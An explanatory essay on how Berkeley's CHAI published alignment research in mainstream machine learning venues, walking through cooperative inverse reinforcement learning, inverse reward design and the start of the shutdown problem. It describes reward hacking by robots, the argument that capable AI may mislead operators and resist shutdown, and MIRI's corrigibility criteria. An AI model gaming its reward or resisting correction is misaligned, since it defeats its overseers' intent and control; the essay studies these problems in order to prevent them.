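# How the Center for Human-Compatible AI published alignment research in mainstream machine learning venues, and what it gained

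## The centre, the conferences and the forums

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. It works on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want rather than a flawed statement of it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, launched the centre in 2016 and directs it. At the time, much of the writing on alignment appeared on a few websites and discussion forums, where a small community read and debated it. CHAI sent most of its papers to the large, selective conferences where AI researchers of every kind publish, because it expected alignment research to achieve little if the people who build AI never took it up. Judging whether the choice of venue led them to take it up requires some knowledge of the research, of how academic careers in AI work, and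 of the forums that were the main alternative.

### A robot that clears the table

Suppose an engineer wants a household robot to clear the table after dinner. Engineers usually specify such a goal with a reward function, a numerical score that tells a learning agent how good each outcome is. This robot gets one point for every dirty plate that leaves the table. While learning by trial and error, it drops a plate into the kitchen bin, which is closer than the sink and earns the same point in less time. From then on, it puts the plates in the bin. The robot hasn't malfunctioned, because it is earning the highest score available under the rule as written. The rule left out the owner's wish to keep her plates, which she never thought to mention.

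Researchers usually model a task like this as a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (where the plates, the robot and the furniture are), a set of actions (grasp, carry, release) and transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. A plate released above a tiled floor, for instance, will probably end in pieces. The last main ingredient is the reward function R(s, a). The robot needs a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of

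R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a point now worth more than a point later. All of this takes R as given, so a more capable robot will only find the bin sooner. If the robot cannot observe the whole state (it may not know whether the dishwasher holds clean plates or dirty ones), the model becomes a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, and the robot has to act on its beliefs about what it cannot see.

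In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the robot watches the owner and infers her reward function from what she does. It might start with two equally likely hypotheses, that she wants only a clear table or that she wants a clear table and unbroken plates. An owner who wants only a clear table would use the nearby bin nine times in ten, while one who also wants unbroken plates would walk to the sink nine times in ten. If the robot sees her walk to the sink, the probability that she wants unbroken plates rises from 0.5 to 0.9 by Bayes' rule, and a second walk raises it to about 0.99.

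The calculation is easy because someone supplied the two hypotheses and a model of how the owner behaves. Without such assumptions, IRL has no unique answer. For example, a reward function that gives zero to everything fits any behaviour, since no action is then better than any other. Mainstream researchers were nonetheless familiar with IRL long before CHAI existed. Andrew Ng, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Russell presented algorithms for it in 2000 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

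CHAI's programme builds on this idea. In the *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*, Russell (2020) called AI designed around a fixed, known objective the "standard model" and set out a new model to replace it. In the new model, the machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer. The machine is explicitly uncertain what that future is, and human behaviour gives it evidence. A table-clearing robot built this way, unsure whether the owner values her plates, has a reason to ask before putting them in the bin.

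### What a conference paper is worth

Important AI papers come out at conferences rather than in journals, where most sciences publish theirs. NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018), ICML and ICLR are the main conferences for machine learning, while AAAI and IJCAI cover AI more broadly. Authors submit a complete paper by a fixed deadline, several referees score it, the authors can usually reply, and a senior reviewer recommends a decision. Acceptance rates vary by year and venue but are mostly between 15 and 30 per cent. Accepted papers make up the main programme and go into the permanent proceedings.

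A doctoral student in the field needs a few such papers to compete for a research post or a professorship, and a professor needs them for tenure and grants. Much of their value is as a signal to people outside the specialism. A hiring committee with nobody who works on alignment can still recognise "ICML" on a CV and infer that the work passed competitive review. In 2021, CHAI treated acceptance itself as news when ICML took two papers with CHAI co-authors.

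CHAI followed this convention when presenting its own graduates. For each of its most prominent former students, Russell listed the number of publications, the number of citations and the h-index (the largest number h such that h of a person's papers have at least h citations each). Rohin Shah, who was about to join the AI company DeepMind, had seven publications, 72 citations and an h-index of 4. Russell added that these figures exclude more than 100 issues of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah's weekly digest of alignment research, which had over 1,700 subscribers.

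A workshop carries the conference's name but is a side event, typically a day long, with its own organisers and a narrow theme. Its referees apply a lighter standard and accept a larger share of submissions. Most workshops publish no formal proceedings, so researchers can present an early version there and submit the finished paper to a main programme later. Workshop papers are useful for finding interested readers, but hiring committees give them much less weight than main-programme papers.

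Main-conference papers and workshop papers are easy to mix up. Russell (2023), in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022 – May 2023*, listed "The Expertise Problem" among the year's conference papers, with the venue "NeurIPS 2022". Further down, he noted that it won an award at the NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop. Counting CHAI's main-programme papers therefore requires checking its lists against the proceedings.

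### CHAI from 2016 to 2026

Berkeley announced the centre at the end of August 2016, with a grant of about $5.5 million from the Open Philanthropy Project. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, described its focus as value alignment, which meant finding new ways to train machines to understand what a person really wants instead of relying only on their initial programming.

Russell started with seven co-investigators who had careers in mainstream AI or cognitive science that did not depend on alignment. TerraSwarm's *PI Pieter Abbeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists them as Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. Abbeel was already known for robot learning, Singh for reinforcement learning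 and Wellman for game-theoretic reasoning.

Russell described CHAI as "intentionally embedded" in Berkeley AI Research (BAIR), the university's main AI lab, which was much larger than CHAI. Until the pandemic, students from both groups worked in a shared 14,000-square-foot space, so CHAI's students spent their days among people who routinely submitted to NeurIPS and ICML. Dragan had helped to found BAIR, and several CHAI investigators sat on its admissions committee.

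In 2020 the centre had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers (about 25 of them PhD students) and five staff. CHAI (2022) repeated those figures word for word, probably without a new count. In September 2026 CHAI's *Our People* listed ten faculty, including seven of the eight founding investigators, and 20 current PhD students. The list is at best a rough guide, since one entry still describes a July 2018 move to Princeton as a future event.

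By these figures, CHAI has stayed about the same size while the events around it have grown. Its annual workshop drew 30 people in 2017 and 150 in 2020, when it took place online. CHAI announced about 250 invitations for the tenth workshop, in June 2026 (*10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop*, 2026). The call for posters listed the founding themes, such as provably beneficial AI and assistance games (CHAI's formal version of the new model), alongside safeguards for large language models, interpretability and AI governance. The centre's researchers still publish at conferences. Its news pages list several papers at NeurIPS 2024 workshops and one at ICML on using social choice theory to combine conflicting human feedback.

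### The stated strategy

CHAI's goal, according to its *About* page, is to "reorient the general thrust of AI research" towards provably beneficial systems. No group of 30 can do that through its own output, so CHAI's mission is largely about other people's research. Russell argued in the 2020 report that solutions are irrelevant if people ignore them, and that the new model must become the normal approach in the mainstream community rather than stay confined to a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". CHAI had therefore aimed most of its papers at the most selective conferences. The report lists NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and IJCAI, plus two more specialised meetings, Uncertainty in AI and Human-Robot Interaction.

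Russell and his staff end the passage by saying they believe these papers helped make AI safety a respectable field within mainstream AI, but they give no measurement to support this. They also had an interest in its being true, since the centre relied mainly on donations.

CHAI also spread its ideas by means other than papers. The same report lists Russell's general-audience book *Human Compatible* (2019), a new edition of his textbook, keynote talks at AI conferences, advice to governments, and a good deal of press and broadcasting. CHAI's *Our Research* also mentions joint work with other AI groups, which the centre considers key to bringing its perspective into mainstream research.

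### MIRI and the forums

The obvious comparison is with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit also in Berkeley, which had worked on alignment for well over a decade when CHAI opened. MIRI's researchers concentrated on foundational questions, such as how an agent should reason about logical facts it has not had time to prove. They published most of their results as technical reports on MIRI's site and discussed them on LessWrong, a public forum that MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. The Alignment Forum, a more specialised site with restricted membership, followed in 2018.

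An author can post an idea on a forum as soon as it is ready, at whatever length it needs, without having to fit it into an MDP or run an experiment to satisfy a referee. Readers vote and comment, and the comments can be as searching as a referee's report, since they often come from the few people who know the subject best. But a forum post does not carry a credential that outsiders recognise. A machine learning professor who has never visited LessWrong cannot tell a post that the site's best readers admire from one that they think confused.

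The two camps always overlapped. Andrew Critch was a MIRI researcher on leave when he helped to launch CHAI, and he became its first research scientist in 2018, according to the *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* on the Timelines wiki. Russell sat on MIRI's advisory board. Shah's newsletter went out on both LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and Lawrence Chan, another CHAI student, blogged on both. In 2015 MIRI took "Corrigibility", its paper on whether an AI system would let its operators correct it or shut it down, to a workshop at AAAI. The overlap continued in 2026, when the *CHAI 2026 workshop open call for posters* appeared on LessWrong.

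One result passed through both systems. At MIRI, Critch and his colleagues conjectured that two programs with limited computing power could cooperate stably by reading each other's source code. Russell reported that the argument was hard to formalise to the standard required for peer review. Critch began the formal version at MIRI and finished it at CHAI, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it in 2019. Formal review seems to have added rigour as well as prestige in this case, although a logic journal is very different from the conferences CHAI was mainly aiming at.

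### Three outcomes and a missing control group

CHAI's choice of venue could have paid off in legitimacy, in citations or in recruitment.

Legitimacy here means that AI researchers with no previous ties to the safety community treat alignment as a proper subject for research. In 2020, CHAI named "legitimacy building" as one of its goals, by which it meant making it easier for other people to engage with the subject, publish on it and write grant proposals about it. Evidence of legitimacy can come from referees' decisions, conference programmes and surveys of researchers.

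Citations are easy to count, and they show that later authors found a paper worth mentioning. With some work, a researcher can also tell whether those authors came from outside alignment. But the counts are hard to interpret when comparing CHAI with the forums, because citation databases index papers far more thoroughly than forum posts, and part of any gap comes from that difference in coverage.

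Recruitment means drawing students and researchers into alignment who would otherwise have worked on something else. It is hard to establish what they would otherwise have done, because a student who joins CHAI may have been committed to alignment for years.

All three raise the question of counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened if CHAI had chosen forums over conferences. CHAI had many other advantages. By 2020 almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries used Russell's textbook, and Berkeley attracts strong applicants whatever its professors work on. Open Philanthropy's support alone came to over $17.1 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. The centre also opened at a good time, a few months after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In the years that followed,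 submissions to the big machine learning conferences grew several-fold and nearly every topic in the field gained readers.

Each of these could have produced the same outcomes by itself. Someone who applied to work with Russell in 2019 might have read a NeurIPS paper, learned AI from his textbook, or heard him on a podcast. NeurIPS and ICML hide authors' names from referees, so an acceptance there depends less on reputation than a later citation does, but this only partly removes the effect of reputation because many authors post a public copy before review. CHAI and MIRI also differed in subject matter as well as venue. CHAI worked on problems that it could state as MDPs and games, which conference referees already knew how to judge, while much of MIRI's work used mathematical logic and might have fared badly at NeurIPS whoever had submitted it.

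Two papers on the shutdown problem perhaps come closest to a fair comparison. MIRI presented one at the AAAI workshop in 2015, and CHAI presented the other in the main programme of IJCAI in 2017. But they differ in more than venue and date. The MIRI paper mostly described the problem and explained why some proposed fixes fail, whereas the CHAI paper, by three Berkeley professors and a student, offered a small game with a solution.

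## Two NeurIPS papers that recast alignment as inferring a hidden reward

CHAI's shutdown game is a special case of a more general model, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, developed with his three supervisors, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. They presented it at NIPS (as NeurIPS was then called) in 2016, and a year later the four published a companion paper there with Smitha Milli. Both papers deal with the problem of the plates in the bin, where an engineer writes a reward function and leaves something out. They turn the worry about machines with the wrong goals into a problem of statistical inference, in which the true reward is hidden and the robot has to infer it. The robot infers it from the human's behaviour in the first paper and from the engineer's faulty reward function in the second.

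### Why watching people is not enough

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) pointed out two flaws in the obvious way to align a robot with someone, which is to have it watch her, infer her reward function by IRL and then maximise that function. The first is that the robot would adopt her reward function as its own. If it learned from watching her morning routine that she values coffee, it would try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot always aim to maximise *her* reward, and use what it observes only to work out what she finds rewarding.

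The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the woman makes her coffee as efficiently as she can, as she would if the robot weren't there. But if she wanted the robot to take over the job, she would slow down. She might explain the steps, show it where she keeps the spare coffee and warn it about leaving the pot on the hotplate. The robot might ask what a button does or make a poor first attempt. None of this fits standard IRL, in which the robot only observes and the human only does the task.

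### The CIRL game

Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors therefore modelled alignment as a game between two players, a human H and a robot R. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Formally, a CIRL game is a tuple

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

Most of this comes from the MDP, including the states S and the discount factor γ. There are two sets of actions, Aᴴ and Aᴿ, because both players act, and the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) depend on what both do. The new element is Θ, a set of possible reward parameters. The reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) depends on which parameter θ in that set is the true one. For the table-clearing robot, θ could be the value the owner places on an unbroken plate.

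The game starts with a first state and a value of θ drawn from the distribution P₀. Only the human sees θ, although the robot also knows the distribution it came from. At each step, both players observe the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward.

Because the human and the robot share a reward, a robot that knows more about θ will earn more for both players, so the human has an incentive to teach and the robot has an incentive to learn. The designer doesn't need to add teaching or learning to the objective. Researchers now generally call games of this kind assistance games and still study them. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, the human again knows the objective and the robot starts without it.

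### Turning two players into one planner

The equivalent of an optimal policy in this game is the pair of policies, one per player, that earns the most reward on average. Finding this pair is usually extremely hard when the players have different information, because each has to consider everything the other might have seen and everything the other might think *they* have seen. In the general case (a decentralised POMDP), the known algorithms take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

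CIRL is easier because only one piece of information, θ, is private. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a technique from control theory to replace the two players with an imaginary coordinator, which sees only what both players can see and so does not see θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule covering every possible θ, such as "if you care about the plates, walk to the sink; otherwise use the bin". The human applies the rule to her own θ, and the coordinator uses her action to update its beliefs about θ by Bayes' rule.

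A single planner with one hidden quantity is an ordinary POMDP. The paper's first theorem shows that this POMDP has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, and that for any pair of policies in the original game, it has a policy that earns the same reward. A game with 100 states and ten possible values of θ becomes a POMDP with 1,000 hidden states. It follows that the robot can play optimally while remembering only the current state and its current belief about θ.

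The reduction still leaves a hard problem, as Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors acknowledged, because the coordinator has so many rules to choose from. If the human has three actions and θ has ten possible values, the coordinator must choose among 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules for her at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later removed the need for this exponential search. The reduction also assumes that the human and the robot can agree on a joint plan in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors called "clearly infeasible in reality". The optimal pair is therefore best understood as an upper limit on how well the two could do together.

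### Paperclips and staples

The paper's most distinctive result concerns apprenticeship learning, where a person demonstrates a task and the robot later performs a similar one alone. In the learning phase, the person's actions give the robot information about θ. In the deployment phase, the robot gets no more information, and a second theorem shows that it should then act as though θ were equal to its average value under the robot's current beliefs.

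The authors used a game about office supplies to prove that an expert's demonstration may not be the best one. The human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is initially equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

An expert in the IRL sense maximises the reward from her own turn and ignores what the robot will infer from her choice. If θ is above 0.5, she makes two paperclips. A robot that assumes she is an expert then concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. At 0.75, 90 paperclips are worth 67.5 and a mixed batch only 50, so the robot makes 90 paperclips.

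Someone whose θ is 0.52 barely prefers paperclips, so this leaves her worse off than the larger mixed batch would. She can get the mixed batch by making one of each. An expert would do that only if θ were exactly 0.5, so the robot infers that she is indifferent, and it makes 50 of each.

| Human makes | Reward on her turn | Robot makes | Reward on its turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.80 | 47.84 |
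| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.04 on her own turn and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

These totals follow from the paper's payoffs, although its own example is someone with θ = 0.49. Two paperclips lead to a total of 92θ and one of each leads to 51, so one of each is better until θ exceeds 51/92, or about 0.554. By symmetry, the lower limit is 41/92, or about 0.446. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report the same limits for the best policy. The robot's response remains correct when it knows that the human plays this way, because θ averages 0.5 between the limits, and a mixed batch is best at that value.

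The example proves the paper's third theorem, that in some apprenticeship games the human's best response to a robot that expects expert behaviour is to behave differently. One example is enough to prove that such games exist, but the gain in this one is small. Averaged over all values of θ, expert demonstration earns 69 points and the cooperative policy about 69.3. The human departs from expert behaviour in only 11 per cent of cases, and doing so adds at most five points, at θ = 0.5.

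### Simulated teachers

The authors then tested whether the advantage carried over to a larger problem. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game. In the second half the robot started from a random square and had to collect reward on its own. The reward of each square was a weighted sum of three or ten features that measured how close the square was to certain known points, and only the human knew the weights.

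Computing the human's exact best response would have taken too long, so the authors used an approximation. The human chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ) · θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, so the first term is the reward the human collects. The second term penalizes misleading the robot by comparing the path's feature totals with φ_θ, the totals the robot would expect on average from someone with her θ. The constant η sets how much she cares about teaching.

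In one illustration, the expert went straight to the best square and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that square's location. When the expert instead took a path through both good areas to teach the robot, the robot's estimate of the whole map improved.

Over 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, teaching beat expert demonstration on all three measures (p < .0001 for each). The main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true reward function. A follow-up experiment varied how competent the robot assumed the human to be, and regret was lowest in the middle of the range. This is because a robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and if it expects perfection, many different reward functions predict the same path.

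However, no people took part in the experiment. The "human" was a program that knew how the robot would interpret its path, so it is not surprising that it taught well. The authors concluded that designers should expect experienced users to adapt their demonstrations to the learner. That is plausible, but the experiment only tested whether such teaching helps the robot learn, not whether people do it.

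### Hidden goals before CHAI

The idea of a machine that helps someone without knowing her goal was older than CHAI. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues presented a version in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* at IJCAI in 2007. Their assistant watches a person, estimates her goal and picks helpful actions, with the goal as the hidden part of a POMDP. They intended it for software that organises tasks for office workers or helps people with dementia. In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* (NIPS 2010), Fern and Tadepalli called the problem a "hidden-goal MDP" and proved that choosing the best action is computationally very hard (PSPACE-complete) even when the outcome of every action is certain. A 2014 journal article by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues gave a fuller account.

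Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors cited the journal article and described the hidden-goal MDP as a special case of CIRL. They wrote that the earlier model treats the human as part of the environment, following a fixed policy that the assistant has to predict, while CIRL treats her as a player who knows that the robot is learning from her. The paperclip example depends on this change, because otherwise the human would have no reason to teach the robot.

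This history makes CIRL's acceptance at NIPS weaker evidence of alignment's legitimacy. NIPS had published the central formal idea six years earlier, in a paper about interactive assistants that did not suggest AI might be dangerous. A referee could have accepted CIRL as a good extension of that work, or of IRL, without being persuaded by anything in its opening paragraphs.

### A reward function as evidence

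*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied the same approach to an engineer who writes down a reward function. In the paper's example, the engineer, Alice, wants her robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects Rob to meet only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function for those. When Rob meets lava, the function still assigns it a reward, though Alice never meant it to cover lava. If that reward is high enough, Rob will drive in.

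"Inverse Reward Design" proposes that Rob treat Alice's function as a clue to what she wants, taking into account where she tested it. The paper compares this with ordinary conversation. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners infer that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Rob should likewise ask which true reward functions would have led Alice to write this one, given the environment she had in mind. The method is called inverse reward design (IRD) because it works backwards through the problem of choosing a reward function that will make an agent behave well, which Singh, one of CHAI's founding investigators, had defined with two colleagues in 2010.

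The rewards in the paper are linear. Each trajectory ξ (a complete path through the environment) has a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and its reward is w · φ(ξ) for some list of weights w. Alice's true weights are w*. She writes down the proxy weights w̃ after considering a training environment M̃. The authors assume that she is more likely to pick a proxy if it produces behaviour in M̃ that is good by her true weights:

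P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

where φ̃ is the average of the features that Rob would experience in M̃ if it followed the proxy. The constant β measures how good Alice is at her job. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and as β grows she becomes more and more likely to pick the best one available. Bayes' rule turns this around and gives Rob its posterior belief about the true weights:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

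P(w) is Rob's prior. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy that Alice could have written. Without Z(w), a candidate w that gives a high reward to everything would always look like a good explanation of what she wrote.

Z(w) also makes the posterior hard to compute, because Rob has to solve a planning problem for each proxy that Alice might have chosen. The paper offers two approximations. The first sums over a limited sample of proxies. The second sums over trajectories instead of proxies, which turns the problem into a familiar form of IRL. Rob works out how it would behave in training under Alice's proxy, treats that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times, and infers her reward from those demonstrations. The more skilled a designer Rob assumes Alice is, the larger β is.

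### What Rob can learn about lava

An example with invented numbers shows how this works. The training map has two routes to the target, a short one across two grass cells and a longer one across four dirt cells. Each dirt cell costs 1 to cross. Rob initially thinks that a grass cell is equally likely to cost 1 or 3, that a lava cell is equally likely to cost 1 or 10, and that the two costs are independent.

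Suppose Alice could have set the cost of grass in her proxy to either 1 or 3, and she wrote 3. Rob takes the dirt route with a proxy cost of 3, but would have crossed the grass with a proxy cost of 1. If grass truly costs 3, the dirt route is better by 2 points, and with β = 1 the probability that Alice would write 3 is e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. If grass truly costs 1, the dirt route is worse by 2 points and the probability is 0.12. Rob's belief that grass costs 3 therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

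Rob learns nothing about lava from the same calculation, because neither route crosses any. The penalty for lava affects neither the numerator nor Z(w), so Alice was exactly as likely to write her proxy if the penalty is 1 as if it is 10, and Rob's belief stays at 0.5. The authors wanted a system that learns about grass but remains uncertain about lava in this way, and they describe it as one that "knows-what-it-knows".

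Rob still has to decide what to do with this uncertainty. Suppose it must now choose between a route with two dirt cells and one lava cell and a detour over eight dirt cells. If Rob takes Alice's proxy literally, and she put no penalty on lava, the lava route has a total penalty of 2 and Rob drives in. If it uses the posterior and minimises the expected penalty, lava counts as 5.5, so the route totals 7.5 against 8 for the detour. Rob drives in again, because it considers only the average penalty for lava and ignores the chance that lava is much worse.

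Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot plan for the worst case. It samples possible weights from the posterior and picks the trajectory whose worst score across the sample is highest. In the example, the lava route could score as low as −12 and the detour always scores −8, so Rob takes the detour.

The route that worst-case planning picks can depend on which outcome counts as zero, a problem the authors examined in an appendix. If Rob scores both routes relative to the lava route, that route is always worth 0. The detour is then worth −5 if lava is harmless and +4 if it isn't. Its worst case is −5, so Rob picks the lava route. The authors tried three reference points and got the best results by setting the zero at the average features from training. In the example, this means comparing both routes with the four cells of dirt that Rob crossed in training, which are worth −4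 whatever lava is like. Rob then takes the detour again.

### The Lavaland experiments

The paper tests the method in Lavaland, a grid world with four types of terrain: target, dirt, grass and lava. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. The authors compared how often the robot's path touched lava when it used IRD and when it took the proxy literally.

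In the two easier of the four versions they ran, the robot had sensors that labelled the terrain. The first tested for side effects, using a proxy reward that did not penalise lava. The second tested for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test maps one labelled lava as the target and the other labelled it as grass. A robot that takes the reward literally may head for a false target, while an IRD robot cannot tell which sensor Alice meant to rely on, so it prefers a target that both confirm.

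In the two harder versions, each cell produced a list of 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain, and the robot had no lava sensor. Alice wanted to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and had forgotten that lava might exist. In one version she fitted a linear reward function to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. In the other she trained a classifier to recognise those terrains and attached her rewards to its output.

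The robot using IRD touched lava less often than the literal robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show the rates only as bars, on axes that run to 0.4 for the easier versions and 0.8 for the harder ones. They describe the method as reliable in the easier versions, and say that the version with the fitted reward function gave essentially the same pattern. The classifier version was much harder for every method. The classifier had to give lava some label, and if it labeled a lava cell "target", the robot saw a reward there.

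The tests favoured the method in some respects. The authors chose their planning method after a preliminary comparison on the side-effect and reward-hacking set-ups, so those two versions did not test it independently. The unfamiliar terrain, lava, was also always bad, and the authors note that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a pot of gold. They expected that the robot would eventually have to ask the designer follow-up questions, and Mindermann, Shah and colleagues added such questions in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018).

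A more basic limitation is that the true reward function has to be among those the robot considers. The authors note that IRD would probably fail in Lavaland if the robot described terrain by its colour values, because no linear function of those would capture what Alice wants. In a later interview, Hadfield-Menell gave the more practical example of Facebook, which has data on how much people engage with the site but no measure of how much they regret it afterwards (Filan, 2021). Uncertainty about the weights on the recorded features does not help when the feature that matters is missing.

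### What happened to the argument about AI risk

By 2016, the argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic had several steps. People are bad at stating what they want. A capable machine will pursue whatever objective it has, including the parts its designers got wrong. A capable enough machine will have reasons to acquire resources, mislead its operators and stop them from switching it off. A superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human, might succeed. The two NIPS papers kept the first two steps, expressed them in robotics terms, and left out the rest.

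The CIRL paper comes closest to the full argument on its first page. It opens with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. It then gives the examples of King Midas and a robot vacuum cleaner that earns its reward for picking up dirt by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again. One sentence mentions the "long-term implications for the future of AI and its relationship to humanity" and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which had brought the risk argument to a wide audience, though the word "superintelligence" appears only in the paper's list of references. The same sentence also mentions the short-term usefulness of the research, and the next is about self-driving cars and personal assistants.

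After its first page, the CIRL paper is about how people teach robots. It represents the loss from misalignment as regret, which its experiment can measure, and human error as random noise in the behaviour of an otherwise expert demonstrator. Paperclips appear in it as office supplies that someone needs. A reader who knew Bostrom's best-known example, a machine that turns the whole world into paperclips, would probably have noticed the allusion. The paper returns to Wiener only in its last sentence, which expresses the hope of building machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along".

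A different introduction could not have added everything that is missing, because the mathematics excludes some of it. A CIRL robot receives the human's reward by definition, so it has no aims of its own to hide from her. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" makes this assumption openly when it compares its model with the economics of employers and employees, stating that employees have their own desires, whereas misalignment in AI comes "entirely from the information asymmetry" between the two sides. The robot in the game therefore cannot deceive the human for its own benefit or seek power for its own sake. The game also assumes that someone knows how to build a machine with this objective. None of the paper's examples includes Wiener's condition that people cannot interfere, although CHAI addressed it directly in the off-switch game.

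The IRD paper left out more. Its introduction mentions Midas but not Wiener or Bostrom. Its main terms, "negative side effect" and "reward hacking", come from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that had already described safety problems in machine learning vocabulary. The body is about inference and planning in unfamiliar terrain. "Value alignment" appears once in the related work, and again in the final sentence as a general field to which the paper contributes. An earlier abstract, which NIPS kept on its page for the talk, uses the example of a car that has learned on clean roads and drives too fast on snow, and doesn't mention lava. The poster page lists transfer learning, reinforcement learning and Markov decision processes as keywords, but nothing about safety.

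NIPS gave the IRD paper an oral presentation. Most of the audience could have taken it for a paper about robots in new environments, but people who followed AI safety recognized it as alignment research. The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017), a report on that year's conference, listed the IRD paper first under "Value alignment papers" and concluded that long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream". The institute had helped fund both papers, so it was not a neutral observer.

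Hadfield-Menell has suggested that he and his co-authors left at least one idea out of the CIRL paper to satisfy referees. He was explaining to Filan, a fellow student of Russell's who hosts a podcast on existential risk from AI, that people can convey only a limited amount about what they want, because nobody can imagine every situation a system might meet and say in advance what it should do. Filan said he hadn't got this from the CIRL paper. Hadfield-Menell replied that it was probably part of the motivation for the paper but not "the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015".

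He was speaking about five years after the event and describing what he thought referees would accept, so the referees' own reports are better evidence of what they did accept. The remark is still useful evidence because the point he left out was so mild. It involved neither superintelligence nor catastrophe, yet he apparently thought it too speculative for NIPS.

A public version of the CIRL paper appeared in June 2016, more than two months before Berkeley announced CHAI. Russell and his students were already writing alignment papers for mainstream conferences, so the centre's policy continued its founders' existing practice.

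In the same interview, Hadfield-Menell was more modest about the research than the paper's closing line, calling assistance games mainly an analytical tool. He thought that building today's systems as solutions to such games would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because no current method could keep track of the right kinds of uncertainty in a system powerful enough to be a threat. He also described a danger in the cooperation that CIRL rewards. A human and a robot could agree on a code in which her movements through a maze spell out her reward function in binary, which would let her tell it almost anything about her preferences. But if the robot decoded the message with a slightly different code, there would be no limit to how badly it might behave, and it could even minimise her reward. A robot that imitated her would learn less about her preferences, but her ordinary mistakes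 would do less damage.

Some of the missing argument returned in Hadfield-Menell's dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which presented IRD and CIRL as parts of a single case about alignment. In the first sentence of the abstract, he worries that capable systems may "subvert meaningful control efforts", and a later chapter deals with codes that the robot misreads. The argument still left out deception. He wrote that a system which exploits the gap between its stated goal and the true one does so without malice, since it cannot observe the true goal.

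## The off-switch game and the limits of its guarantee

The two NIPS papers did not address resistance to shutdown, which Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues had already formulated as a technical problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). Three of the four authors worked at MIRI, which released the text three months before the AAAI workshop in a website announcement, *New paper* (2014). *Corrigibility* defined an AI system as corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to build one. CHAI replied with a proof that a robot will leave its off switch alone under certain conditions, and the argument since then has been about those conditions.

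### The shutdown problem

In the MIRI model, an agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function (a score for outcomes, much like a reward function) for the agent's normal work, which they may have got wrong, and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent:

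- shuts down if they press the button
- doesn't try to stop them from pressing it
- doesn't press it itself or trick them into pressing it
- builds other machines only if those obey the button too
- otherwise gets on with its normal work

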